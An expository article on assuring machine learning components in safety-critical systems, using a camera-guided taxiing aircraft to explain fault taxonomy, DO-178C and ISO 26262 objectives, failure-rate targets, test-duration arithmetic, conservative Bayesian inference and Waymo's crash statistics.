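# Assuring machine learning components in safety-critical systems: fault prevention and runtime monitoring

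## What assurance requires, and the choice between preventing faults and monitoring for them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, radiation therapy machines and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. Before such a system enters service, its maker usually has to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that dangerous failures will be rare enough. Assurance is the work of justifying that claim. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound, so making a system more reliable than it used to be is not enough.

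For software, industry has met this demand mostly by controlling how people write and check the code. This approach doesn't fit machine learning (ML), because nobody writes the model that determines the system's behaviour. Engineers collect examples, and an algorithm produces the model by adjusting a large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. An *ML component* is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from such a model, together with the processing the model needs to run. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* attributes the difficulty to the assumption in conventional techniques that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. Engineers disagree about what should replace that explanation. Some want evidence about the trained model, while others want simpler equipment around it that catches its mistakes.

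### The taxiing aircraft

The running example is an aircraft that taxis towards the runway with no pilot steering. A camera films the pavement ahead, and a neural network estimates from each frame the distance in metres between the aircraft and the painted centreline. A controller, a short piece of ordinary code, turns the nose wheel to bring that estimate to zero. The aircraft moves at 10 metres per second, the network produces ten estimates a second, and the wheels leave the pavement if the aircraft strays more than 5 metres from the line. All numbers in the example, here and later, are invented for illustration.

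Real systems resemble this set-up. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) worked on an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to track the centreline of a runway. *Case Study: Analysis of Autonomous Center line Tracking Neural Networks*, a paper in NASA's archive, examines a network from an industrial partner that takes a runway image and outputs the sideways distance from the line and the error in heading. Boeing (2025) also reported a test of automated taxiing in which a single-engine Cessna taxied back and forth at a NASA facility in California, its pilots largely hands off, while engineers sent digital commands from a trailer.

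Because the controller steers by the estimate, an error in the estimate causes an error in position. Suppose the network always places the aircraft 2 metres too far to the right. The controller steers left until the estimate is zero, and the aircraft settles 2 metres left of the line, which is harmless. If the estimate is 6 metres out, the controller steers the wheels onto the grass, even though its code is correct. A single bad frame hardly matters, because the aircraft rolls only 1 metre before the next one arrives, so the dangerous errors are large ones that persist over many frames.

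### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary of faults and failures goes back to a joint committee of computing specialists formed in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the 2004 version, which distinguishes three terms that people often mix up. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. A fault can lie dormant until a particular input activates it, and many errors never affect the service the system delivers.

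Suppose nobody thought to include wet pavement under a low sun in the images used to train the taxiing network. The gap leaves a fault in the network, which responds to a strip of glare much as it does to paint. The fault stays dormant through weeks of dry weather. Then one wet evening glare activates it, the network's internal values go wrong, and the network fails by producing an estimate that is off by 6 metres. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a component's failure acts as a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the same chain now begins in the aircraft. The wrong estimate produces a wrong steering command, and the aircraft fails only when it leaves the pavement. Any safeguard has the few seconds between the wrong estimate and that moment to catch the error.

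They also define failure relative to the system's purpose rather than its specification. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, in which case the fault is in the specification. A requirement to report the distance to the nearest painted line would have this fault, because at a junction the nearest line may lead down the wrong taxiway.

The same taxonomy sorts the countermeasures into four:

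- *Fault prevention* keeps faults from getting in. For the taxiing network, that could mean collecting images on wet evenings before training starts.
- *Fault removal* finds faults and takes them out, for instance by testing on wet evenings and retraining after bad results.
- *Fault tolerance* avoids failure although faults are present, by detecting errors and recovering from them.
- *Fault forecasting* estimates how many faults remain, how often they will cause trouble and how bad the trouble will be.

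Avižienis and colleagues group fault prevention with fault removal as "fault avoidance", the attempt to build a fault-free system, and Bloomfield and Rushby also use that term. Below, *fault prevention* is used instead to cover both, meaning everything developers do before release to keep faults out or remove them.

Fault tolerance for an ML component usually combines a *runtime monitor* with a *fallback*. The monitor checks the component's inputs, internal state or outputs during operation, and the fallback is a simpler action or controller that takes over when the monitor rejects the component. On the taxiway, the fallback might be to brake. A monitor can raise a false alarm or fail to raise one when it should. Avižienis and colleagues call a monitor's effectiveness its coverage, meaning the probability that it works given that an error has occurred. They regard a lack of coverage as a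 severe limit on what fault tolerance can achieve.

### How engineers assure conventional software

The steering controller is conventional code, so it shows the established process at its most comfortable.

Assurance begins with hazard analysis. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, where risk combines the harm's frequency and severity. How much risk is tolerable is a social judgement, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US scientific advisory body, notes that it differs even between commercial and military use of the same aircraft. In one common method, HAZOP, analysts take each signal and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. For example, if the distance estimate is late, the controller steers by where the aircraft used to be. The analysts then choose safeguards,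 which can create new hazards. Automatic braking protects an aircraft drifting off the pavement, but it can also strand one on an active runway.

This produces requirements, which state what the system must achieve in the world and what it may assume about its surroundings. Those assumptions include the *operating domain*, the stated conditions in which the system may operate, such as daylight and a minimum visibility. Bloomfield and Rushby rate producing the requirements among the hardest and most fault-prone steps in the whole process.

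Engineers next refine the requirements into a specification precise enough to program from. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe defines this formally. Let ψ describe the conditions at the start and φ the required result. A program S is functionally correct if, whenever ψ holds and S runs, S terminates in a state where φ holds. For the steering controller, ψ might require that the estimate lies between −10 and +10 metres and is less than 0.2 seconds old. φ might require that the commanded wheel angle is at most 15 degrees and turns the aircraft towards the line. A tester can also use this specification to decide whether the output for any input is correct. Goodloe calls such specifications actionable, and most of the later steps depend on them.

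Developers also follow conservative coding rules. They typically avoid recursion and dynamic memory allocation, for example, so that they can put firm limits on the resources the program uses. They keep traces, which are records that link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise that code, and link every line of code back to a requirement. Tracing code back to requirements helps developers find lines that no requirement calls for, which may cause unintended behaviour.

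According to Bloomfield and Rushby, verification must show that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements, that the code is correct and complete with respect to the specification, and that any code that no requirement calls for does no harm. The National Academies distinguish verification, which concerns whether developers built the system correctly, from validation, which concerns whether they built the right system. Engineers draw the whole sequence as a V, with the steps from requirements to code going down one side and tests of larger and larger assemblies going up the other.

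DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011, is the governing document for software in civil aviation. It sets objectives but prescribes few methods for meeting them, and the developer has to show that the project's activities meet the objectives. The number of objectives depends on the software level, which engineers derive from the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft.

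| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew less able to operate the aircraft | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significantly smaller safety margin or heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
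| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means that the person who verifies an item must be someone other than the person who wrote it. The testing also gets stricter with the level. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. For a rule that applies the brakes if the estimate is out of date and the aircraft is moving, two tests are enough to make the decision come out both true and false. Level A needs a third, because the tests must make each condition false separately while the other stays true.

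The general name for such a grade is *integrity level*. IEC 61508, the cross-industry standard for electronic safety systems, has Safety Integrity Levels 1 to 4, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles, has Automotive Safety Integrity Levels A to D. D is the strictest grade for a car, whereas A is the strictest for an aircraft. Another car standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the situation exceeds what the system can do, much like glare on a wet taxiway.

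All these schemes grade the rigour of the development work rather than measure how often the software fails. Avižienis and colleagues explain that assessors relied mainly on the development process because there was no accepted way to calculate safety as a probability for accidental design faults. An integrity level therefore rests on the inference that careful work leaves few faults and that few faults cause few failures. The safety record of airliners is good evidence for this inference when people write the software.

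### How a network gets its behaviour

The first layer of a neural network multiplies the brightness of each pixel in the image by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results, using its own weights, and the last layer produces the estimate. We write f(x; w) for the estimate the network gives for image x when its weights are w. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and a few settings of the training procedure, called hyperparameters, but not the weights. The weights start at arbitrary values, so the first estimates are worthless.

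Training fixes that. In supervised learning, the usual approach for a task like this, engineers assemble N images and attach to each image xᵢ a label yᵢ, here the true distance from the centreline. They then define a loss, a measure of how badly the estimates fit the labels:

L(w) = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

An image with a true distance of 1.5 metres and an estimate of 2.3 metres adds 0.8², or 0.64, to the sum. For every weight, the training algorithm works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process many thousands of times. Engineers keep some labelled images out of training and use them afterwards to check how well the network does on new images.

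Nobody has written down what a centreline looks like. Goodloe sums this up by saying that "the data is the algorithm". Requiring the estimate to stay within half a metre of the truth is easy, but nobody knows how to refine that requirement into the rule about pixels that a programmer would need. The training examples have to replace the rule, and the National Academies point out that they do so incompletely because no data set can hold every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that for an image that falls between two training images, the output should fall between their labels. Only some of DO-178C's objectives still apply to software developed this way.

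Assurance also depends on whether the model's weights can change after release. In a *frozen model* they cannot. The FAA calls such a model "learned" AI and distinguishes it from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. In a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, the agency says a learned model can be assured during design and validation, as other equipment is. A learning model may "adapt in a manner that degrades performance", according to the FAA roadmap as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, and evidence gathered before release would then no longer describe the system in use. The training method does not determine which kind a model is. Goodloe describes reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error for a reward, as something that happens in operation, but developers can also run it in a simulator and freeze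 the result. The taxiing network is frozen, so it will not change after it has been examined, but it will still receive images unlike any that its developers tested.

### Assure the model, or guard against it

Bloomfield and Rushby call the two positions the "trustworthiness" and "dependability" perspectives. The trustworthiness perspective bases assurance on the model itself and on how its developers trained, restricted and tested it. Much of the work at EASA, the European aviation regulator, takes this approach. EASA wants evidence on a model's requirements, data, verification and robustness, and it describes a W-shaped process that adapts the V-shaped development process to include checks on the data and the training. The dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, gives the model little or no credit and bases assurance on simpler guards around it. They hold that fault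 avoidance cannot be the main strategy for ML.

Researchers have tried both approaches on aircraft taxiing. Fremont and colleagues used the VerifAI toolkit to generate runway scenarios, search for failures, and debug and retrain the network. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) assumes that current methods cannot verify or certify a learned component, so it demonstrates an architecture meant to keep the aircraft safe during operation.

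The two positions are closer in practice than in theory. A guard needs information about its surroundings, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that in many systems it cannot get this without ML of its own. They therefore expect a spectrum of designs that differ in how much their assurance relies on the model. Taxiing along a centreline is an easier case, because satellite positioning and an airport map can provide a check that is independent of the camera. That check would not detect a baggage cart left on the taxiway, however, because the map would not show it.

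## Setting a failure-rate target and finding how far testing can reach it

Whether assurance rests on the model or on a guard around it, the first step is to set a *failure-rate target*, the highest rate of dangerous failures that a regulator or operator will accept. Engineers state the target per hour for equipment that works continuously, such as steering, and per demand for equipment that acts only when needed, such as a reactor shutdown system.

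### Where the targets come from

The best-known failure-rate target comes from commercial aviation. A catastrophic failure condition, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be so unlikely that it is "not anticipated to occur" in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this requirement into a rate. All the aircraft of a modern type together make about 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, for a total of up to 1.5 billion hours. The failure rate must therefore be no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

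A target for cars naturally starts from how safely people drive now. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, and there are a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that a driverless car should be about ten times safer, which allows one death per billion miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, which they round up to 10⁻⁷.

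A target for cars is partly a guess about what the public will tolerate, and ten times safer than human drivers may not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who said that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. A target 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers would be 3 × 10⁻⁹ or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, close to the aircraft figure or beyond it. Experience so far supports Diess. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note that two crashes were enough to shut down whole programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

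Suppose the regulator accepts that the taxiing aircraft may leave the pavement once per million hours of taxiing, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. Developers of neural networks usually report accuracy per image, which is a different measure. The network makes 36,000 estimates an hour, so if it is right on 99.9% of frames, it is still wrong on 36 every hour. Those errors do no harm if they are scattered through the hour, but 36 in a row would last 3.6 seconds and could take the aircraft off the pavement.

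### How long a test has to run

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is then e^(−rT). A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out rates above the target, so the test must be long enough that a system with a rate of r would probably have failed by now. For 95% confidence, the chance of a clean run at that rate must be 5%:

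e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy on test | With 1,000 copies on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Testing to the taxiing target needs 3 million hours of taxiing, which would take a hundred aircraft about ten years at eight hours a day each.

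Passing such a test is also harder than meeting the target. A system whose true failure rate exactly equals the target passes only one time in twenty, and a system ten times better still fails the test about a quarter of the time. One failure during the test raises the total needed from 3/r to about 4.7/r hours, so Bloomfield and Rushby overstate the increase when they call the number of tests needed after a failure astronomical. In practice, though, developers usually respond to a failure by changing the system, so the hours before the change were spent testing a different version.

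Two papers from 1993 set out these limits for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli showed that testing software against aircraft-level targets would take too long to be feasible. They also ruled out a shortcut used for hardware, where engineers can test two channels separately at modest failure rates and multiply the rates if the channels fail independently. Separately written programs can fail on the same difficult inputs, and demonstrating that they don't would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

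Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at what a clean record predicts. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about the failure rate beforehand and treats all values as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

T / (T + t)

So the chance of the system running as long again without failure is 50%, and the chance of it running ten times as long again is 9%. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including the quality of the development process and the trend in failures as developers fix faults. They concluded that it could not justify claims near 10⁻⁹ either.

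Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the corresponding calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They took the human fatality rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the cars' fatality rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because the statistical error only becomes that small after about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

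### What makes the hours count

These figures assume that every hour of testing is a fair sample of the hours to come. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how demanding that is even for a target as modest as 10⁻³. The main conditions, applied to the taxiing network, are:

- *Random sampling from real use.* The tests must contain each kind of situation as often as service will. If a tenth of real taxiing happens on wet pavement, so must a tenth of the testing. Simply driving around a convenient airport doesn't achieve this.
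- *A faithful environment.* A simulator or test track has to reproduce whatever affects the outcome, including glare and dirt on the lens.
- *A correct judge of each result.* Something must establish the aircraft's true position independently of the network. If the judge misses failures, the measured rate will be too low.
- *Conditions that stay the same.* The system and its surroundings must behave in service as they did in the test. Freezing the model keeps its weights the same, but the airport can still change after release.

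Frames from one journey are also poor substitutes for separate tests. An hour of video contains 36,000 of them, but they share the same pavement, weather and camera, so a network that handles one will usually handle the next. Testers need many different journeys, which take time to collect.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing a complete system may be feasible where developers can automate the tests or trust a realistic simulation. This is harder for road vehicles, because their surroundings vary so much and they constantly interact with them. Developers who rely on simulation also need to assure the simulator.

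### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Airliners do win approval against a target of 10⁻⁹ because the development process gives their makers reasons to think that few or no faults remain. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines that confidence with evidence from a feasible amount of testing.

Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a prior, a complete probability distribution over the possible failure rates. The prior is fixed before the test and updated with the results. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify every detail of one. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that filling in the details by assumption risks "dangerously unsound reasoning". With conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor only has to state a belief they can defend, such as 80% confidence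 that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and CBI uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

The simplest version starts from a probability p that the system contains no faults and so will never fail. With the remaining probability, 1 − p, it has faults and fails at some unknown rate q. After n hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another m hours is

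[p + (1 − p)e^(−q(n+m))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−qn)]

The assessor doesn't know q, so CBI uses the value that makes this chance smallest. A very high q would almost certainly have shown up during the test, and a very low q would do little harm afterwards, so the worst value lies between them.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of 95% confidence that the system is fault-free, and conclude that n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Putting p = 0.95 and m = 10n into the formula gives a chance of at least 96%, compared with 9% for the assessor who knew nothing beforehand.

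Most of that 96% comes from the prior. An assessor who is 95% sure that a system will never fail is already at least 95% sure, before any testing, that it will survive any given period. Testing can raise strong confidence somewhat, but it can't make up for a weak prior. If p is 0.5, the same test guarantees only a 60% chance of surviving another 10n hours, and if p is 0.1, only 16%.

This is a serious problem for an ML component. For conventional code, the prior comes from reviews, from traces linking requirements to code, and sometimes from mathematical proof. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a trained model can't be understood well enough to justify such confidence, because its developers arrived at its behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. It is also hard to believe that a model is fault-free when it gets some of its test images wrong. The taxiing network will misjudge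 some frames, but it is not yet known how often those misjudgements last long enough to matter.

An assessor can start instead from confidence that the failure rate is low, without claiming that it is zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* finds that CBI could reduce the required road testing to a feasible level for a developer who already has relatively high confidence in the car. The developer still needs a basis for that confidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example that starts from 80% confidence and transfers evidence from one operating domain to another. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain, adding 1,000 from the old one raises the final confidence from 84% to about 90%. More scenarios from the old domain beyond these would hardly help, because the initial assumptions limit the final confidence.

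Earlier CBI methods covered only tests without failures, because they were used for systems such as nuclear protection, where any failure is serious. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adapts CBI for cars with a version that can also use tests in which failures occurred, as they do in large amounts of road driving.

People who favour assuring the model itself can reasonably argue that evidence about its data, training and robustness should give an assessor some prior confidence. But the arithmetic shows how much prior confidence they need, and it takes much stronger evidence to make an assessor 95% sure than 50% sure.

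### Expanding a fleet in stages

Even with CBI, a system that must run for 10⁹ hours would need 10⁸ hours of testing. *Bootstrapping* reduces the testing needed before deployment by starting with a shorter period of operation. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a new system may run for only 10⁵ hours in its first year, because few copies exist. With a strong prior, 10⁴ hours of testing can support confidence for that year. If the year passes without a failure, its hours count as further evidence and support a larger fleet in the next. Each stage can be ten times as long as all previous testing and operation combined, so five stages lead from 10⁴ hours to more than 10⁹.

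*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the same reasoning to airliners. Flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. The tests are too few to justify confidence over the aircraft's whole service life, but together with the earlier assurance work they can justify confidence in the few aircraft that will fly during the first six months.

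Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the next stage can be only one nineteenth as long as the existing failure-free record if it is to have a 95% chance of no failure. A million safe hours of fleet operation could therefore justify only about 53,000 more. A clean record alone falls far short of justifying a tenfold expansion.

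Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman accepts the method when it rests on justified prior confidence, as theirs does. They concede his point that the estimated risk is higher for early users and falls with experience, but they consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day. Their argument holds for a flight control program with a strong assurance case. For a fleet that depends on an ML component, the developer would first have to show that the initial risk is tolerable, which is difficult without justified prior confidence. That confidence is easier to establish for a guard written as conventional code, which is one attraction of the guarded designs that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer.

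According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Bishop and colleagues argue that developers of driverless cars will bootstrap anyway and that the developers' early safety claims have a real chance of being wrong. They therefore offer a CBI method for limiting the risk as deployment expands. The method ties each stage of deployment to a conservative estimate of failure-free operation over a limited future period, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes. This controls exposure, but the estimates still depend on the prior.

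The process can continue after a failure. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the causes, and the FAA can order corrections or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect.

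### What the largest driverless fleet can show

In September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo published crash figures up to the end of June. By then, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

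| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes per million miles, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) |

The crash counts in the table are derived from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals are calculated from those counts using Waymo's stated exact Poisson method. With only three serious crashes, the highest plausible rate is 14 times the lowest, but even the highest is about 85% below the human figure. The true count could be above three, because Waymo identifies serious crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown when it cannot obtain a report.

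Independent work by Teoh and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They studied about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a driver from 2021 to 2024. At the time, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US road safety regulator, whereas people often don't report crashes. To make the two comparable, the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 64 driverless Waymo crashes met that standard. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The exact Poisson interval for Waymo's rate is about 1.0 to 1.6. The judgements are subjective and the mileage comes from Waymo, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

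The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limitations that the researchers acknowledge. The cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, so the result does not extend to freeway driving. The cars also often drove empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo responds to the second limitation that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag deployments is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

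To compare this record with the targets, we can again assume an average speed of 30 miles per hour. The fleet's mileage then equals about 9 million hours of driving, and the upper limit for serious crashes is roughly 10⁻⁶ per hour. Waymo's data can therefore support claims about injuries, and about serious crashes down to approximately that rate.

There is not yet enough data to do the same for deaths. Waymo considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes and publishes no separate figure for them. Teoh and colleagues found no reported fatal crash in the 50 million miles they studied, but by the 3/r rule this only rules out rates above 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human average. Even 271.3 million miles without a death would lower that limit only to about the human average. Demonstrating the target of one death per billion miles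 would take 3 billion miles without a death, 11 times the distance so far, and a target ten times stricter would take 30 billion.

The record is also hard to use for approving a particular model. Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware releases because each release alone would have too few for useful statistics. The cars can also ask remote staff for help in unusual situations. The crash rates therefore describe a changing service, including its human support and safeguards, rather than a single fixed network. Waymo decides whether a new release is ready before deploying it, without using these rates. It relies on separate acceptance criteria and a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

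## Checking which rules for conventional software a trained network can meet

For conventional code, much of an assessor's confidence before testing comes from the development rules that the programmers followed. To claim the same confidence, the developer of the taxiing network has to find out which of those rules a trained network can meet. The developer must show that the code on the aircraft computes the network as it came out of training, and that the trained network gives the right distance for the images the camera will see. Conventional rules can largely settle whether the code matches the trained network, but they provide very little evidence that the network's distances are right.

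### The code that runs the network

The aircraft stores a network as a short program and a long list of weights. The program computes a weighted sum for each unit in each layer and replaces negative sums with zero. Engineers call this inference.

The inference program suits DO-178C, the aviation software standard, fairly well. Its specification is plain arithmetic, so a tester can work out the correct result for any input. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −2 and inputs 3 and 1 has a total of −0.5, so it must output zero. The program also does the same number of multiplications for every image, which makes its running time and memory use easier to bound.

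Faults can still enter during conversion. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers, with software that may not be suitable for an aircraft, and then convert it for a smaller onboard computer. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies. Engineers can look for these with back-to-back testing, in which they run the same images through the trained model and the onboard code and compare the outputs. The code passes if, for example, the model estimates 1.372 metres and the code estimates 1.371. The test checks whether the two agree, not whether they are accurate, so if glare puts the model's estimate 6 metres out, the onboard code should reproduce that error and pass.

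### Where the DO-178C objectives break down

Under DO-178C, developers refine requirements in stages. A high-level requirement describes what the software must do, such as estimating a distance to within half a metre. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. For conventional software, an engineer works out the low-level requirements and a reviewer checks that they satisfy the high-level ones. For a network, training replaces the engineer's work but produces no readable low-level requirements for the reviewer to check.

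*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes treating the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. The idea comes from model-based development, where engineers draw a diagram of a control system and derive the code from it. A programmer can likewise write inference code from a network, since the network consists of simple arithmetic. But engineers can also read a control diagram and compare it with the high-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that nobody can review a large set of weights this way, and that testing the network on data can only partly make up for the missing review.

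They also considered classing the weights as a *parameter data item*, DO-178C's term for a separate file, such as a configuration table, that changes how a program behaves. This would not have solved the problem, because the standard requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from such a file. That is practical for a small table but, in their view, impossible for a large network.

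Traceability fails for a related reason. A developer can trace each line of inference code to the formula for a layer, but neither the individual lines nor the weights represent design choices that can be traced to a specific requirement, such as "ignore the painted line at the pavement's edge". Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to ML.

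By contrast, a network easily meets the objectives for structural coverage of its code. Apart from its loops, the inference program contains essentially one decision, which is whether a unit's total is negative. A single photograph will produce negative totals in some units and positive totals in others, so running the program on it executes every statement and produces both outcomes of the decision. Level A's stricter criterion adds no further requirement, because each decision contains only one condition. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment on real networks in which one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage.

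Full coverage is little evidence that the network works. If we replaced all the trained weights with random numbers and ran the same photograph again, coverage would almost certainly still be 100%, although the distance estimates would be worthless. This is because coverage depends on the code, and everything the network has learned is in the weights.

Coverage is useful for conventional software because it can expose unintended functions. Suppose the steering controller contains a leftover branch for towing that no requirement mentions. Tests written from the requirements never reach the branch, so the coverage report shows a gap and somebody investigates. The network's response to glare comes from the same multiplications and weights that find the painted line, rather than from a separate branch, so a coverage report cannot reveal it and a programmer cannot simply delete it. Cofer adds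 that structural coverage cannot detect missing requirements or insufficient data either.

Researchers have proposed measures for networks, such as the share of units that the tests activate. Goodloe considers this measure easy to satisfy but not very meaningful. A test set could activate every unit on dry pavement without including any wet evenings.

The aviation industry has reached much the same diagnosis. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI, which began by comparing existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems with the way developers build ML components. The result was a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which EUROCAE publishes as ER-022 and SAE as AIR6988. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its concerns include:

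- specifications that consist of data, which existing methods for capturing and tracing requirements do not handle
- gaps in the training data that lead to unintended behaviour, which conventional verification is poor at finding
- behaviour that designers and users cannot easily explain
- components with only statistical measures of performance, which engineers must connect to conventional systems built on firmer guarantees.

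Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it concludes traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. This is consistent with keeping most of them and supplementing them.

### Road vehicles, and hazards with nothing broken

The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 has similar gaps. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the 75 techniques in the standard's part on software development and assessed the 34 that apply to individual software units. They found that about 40% of those 34 do not apply to an ML component. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, cannot apply to a set of weights. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers read code line by line. Some work unchanged, including tests at the boundaries of the input range and fault injection, in which engineers break connections or alter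 weights to see the effect.

Simply counting the techniques that carry over overstates how well the standard suits trained networks, because most of the highly recommended ones that carry over directly belong to the lower integrity levels, where safety depends on them least. Salay and colleagues suggest stating each technique's purpose instead of its details. The rule on variable names, for example, would become a requirement to use accepted methods for making the implementation clear. This would stop the standard from favouring particular programming languages, but developers would still need a method that makes a network's weights clear.

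They also identify a more basic conflict. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component's behaviour completely and verify each refinement against the specification. A training set is incomplete, so it cannot serve as that specification. Some tasks may have no complete specification. For example, people recognise pedestrians partly from examples and cannot reduce the category to rules. Salay and colleagues therefore recommend conventional programming for any function that engineers can specify fully. For perception, they would relax the requirement and accept partial specifications, such as a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. The taxiing network could have a similar rule. The aircraft rolls only 1 metre between frames, so its sideways distance from the line cannot change by more than that. The rule would catch a sudden jump in the estimate but miss an error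 that built up gradually.

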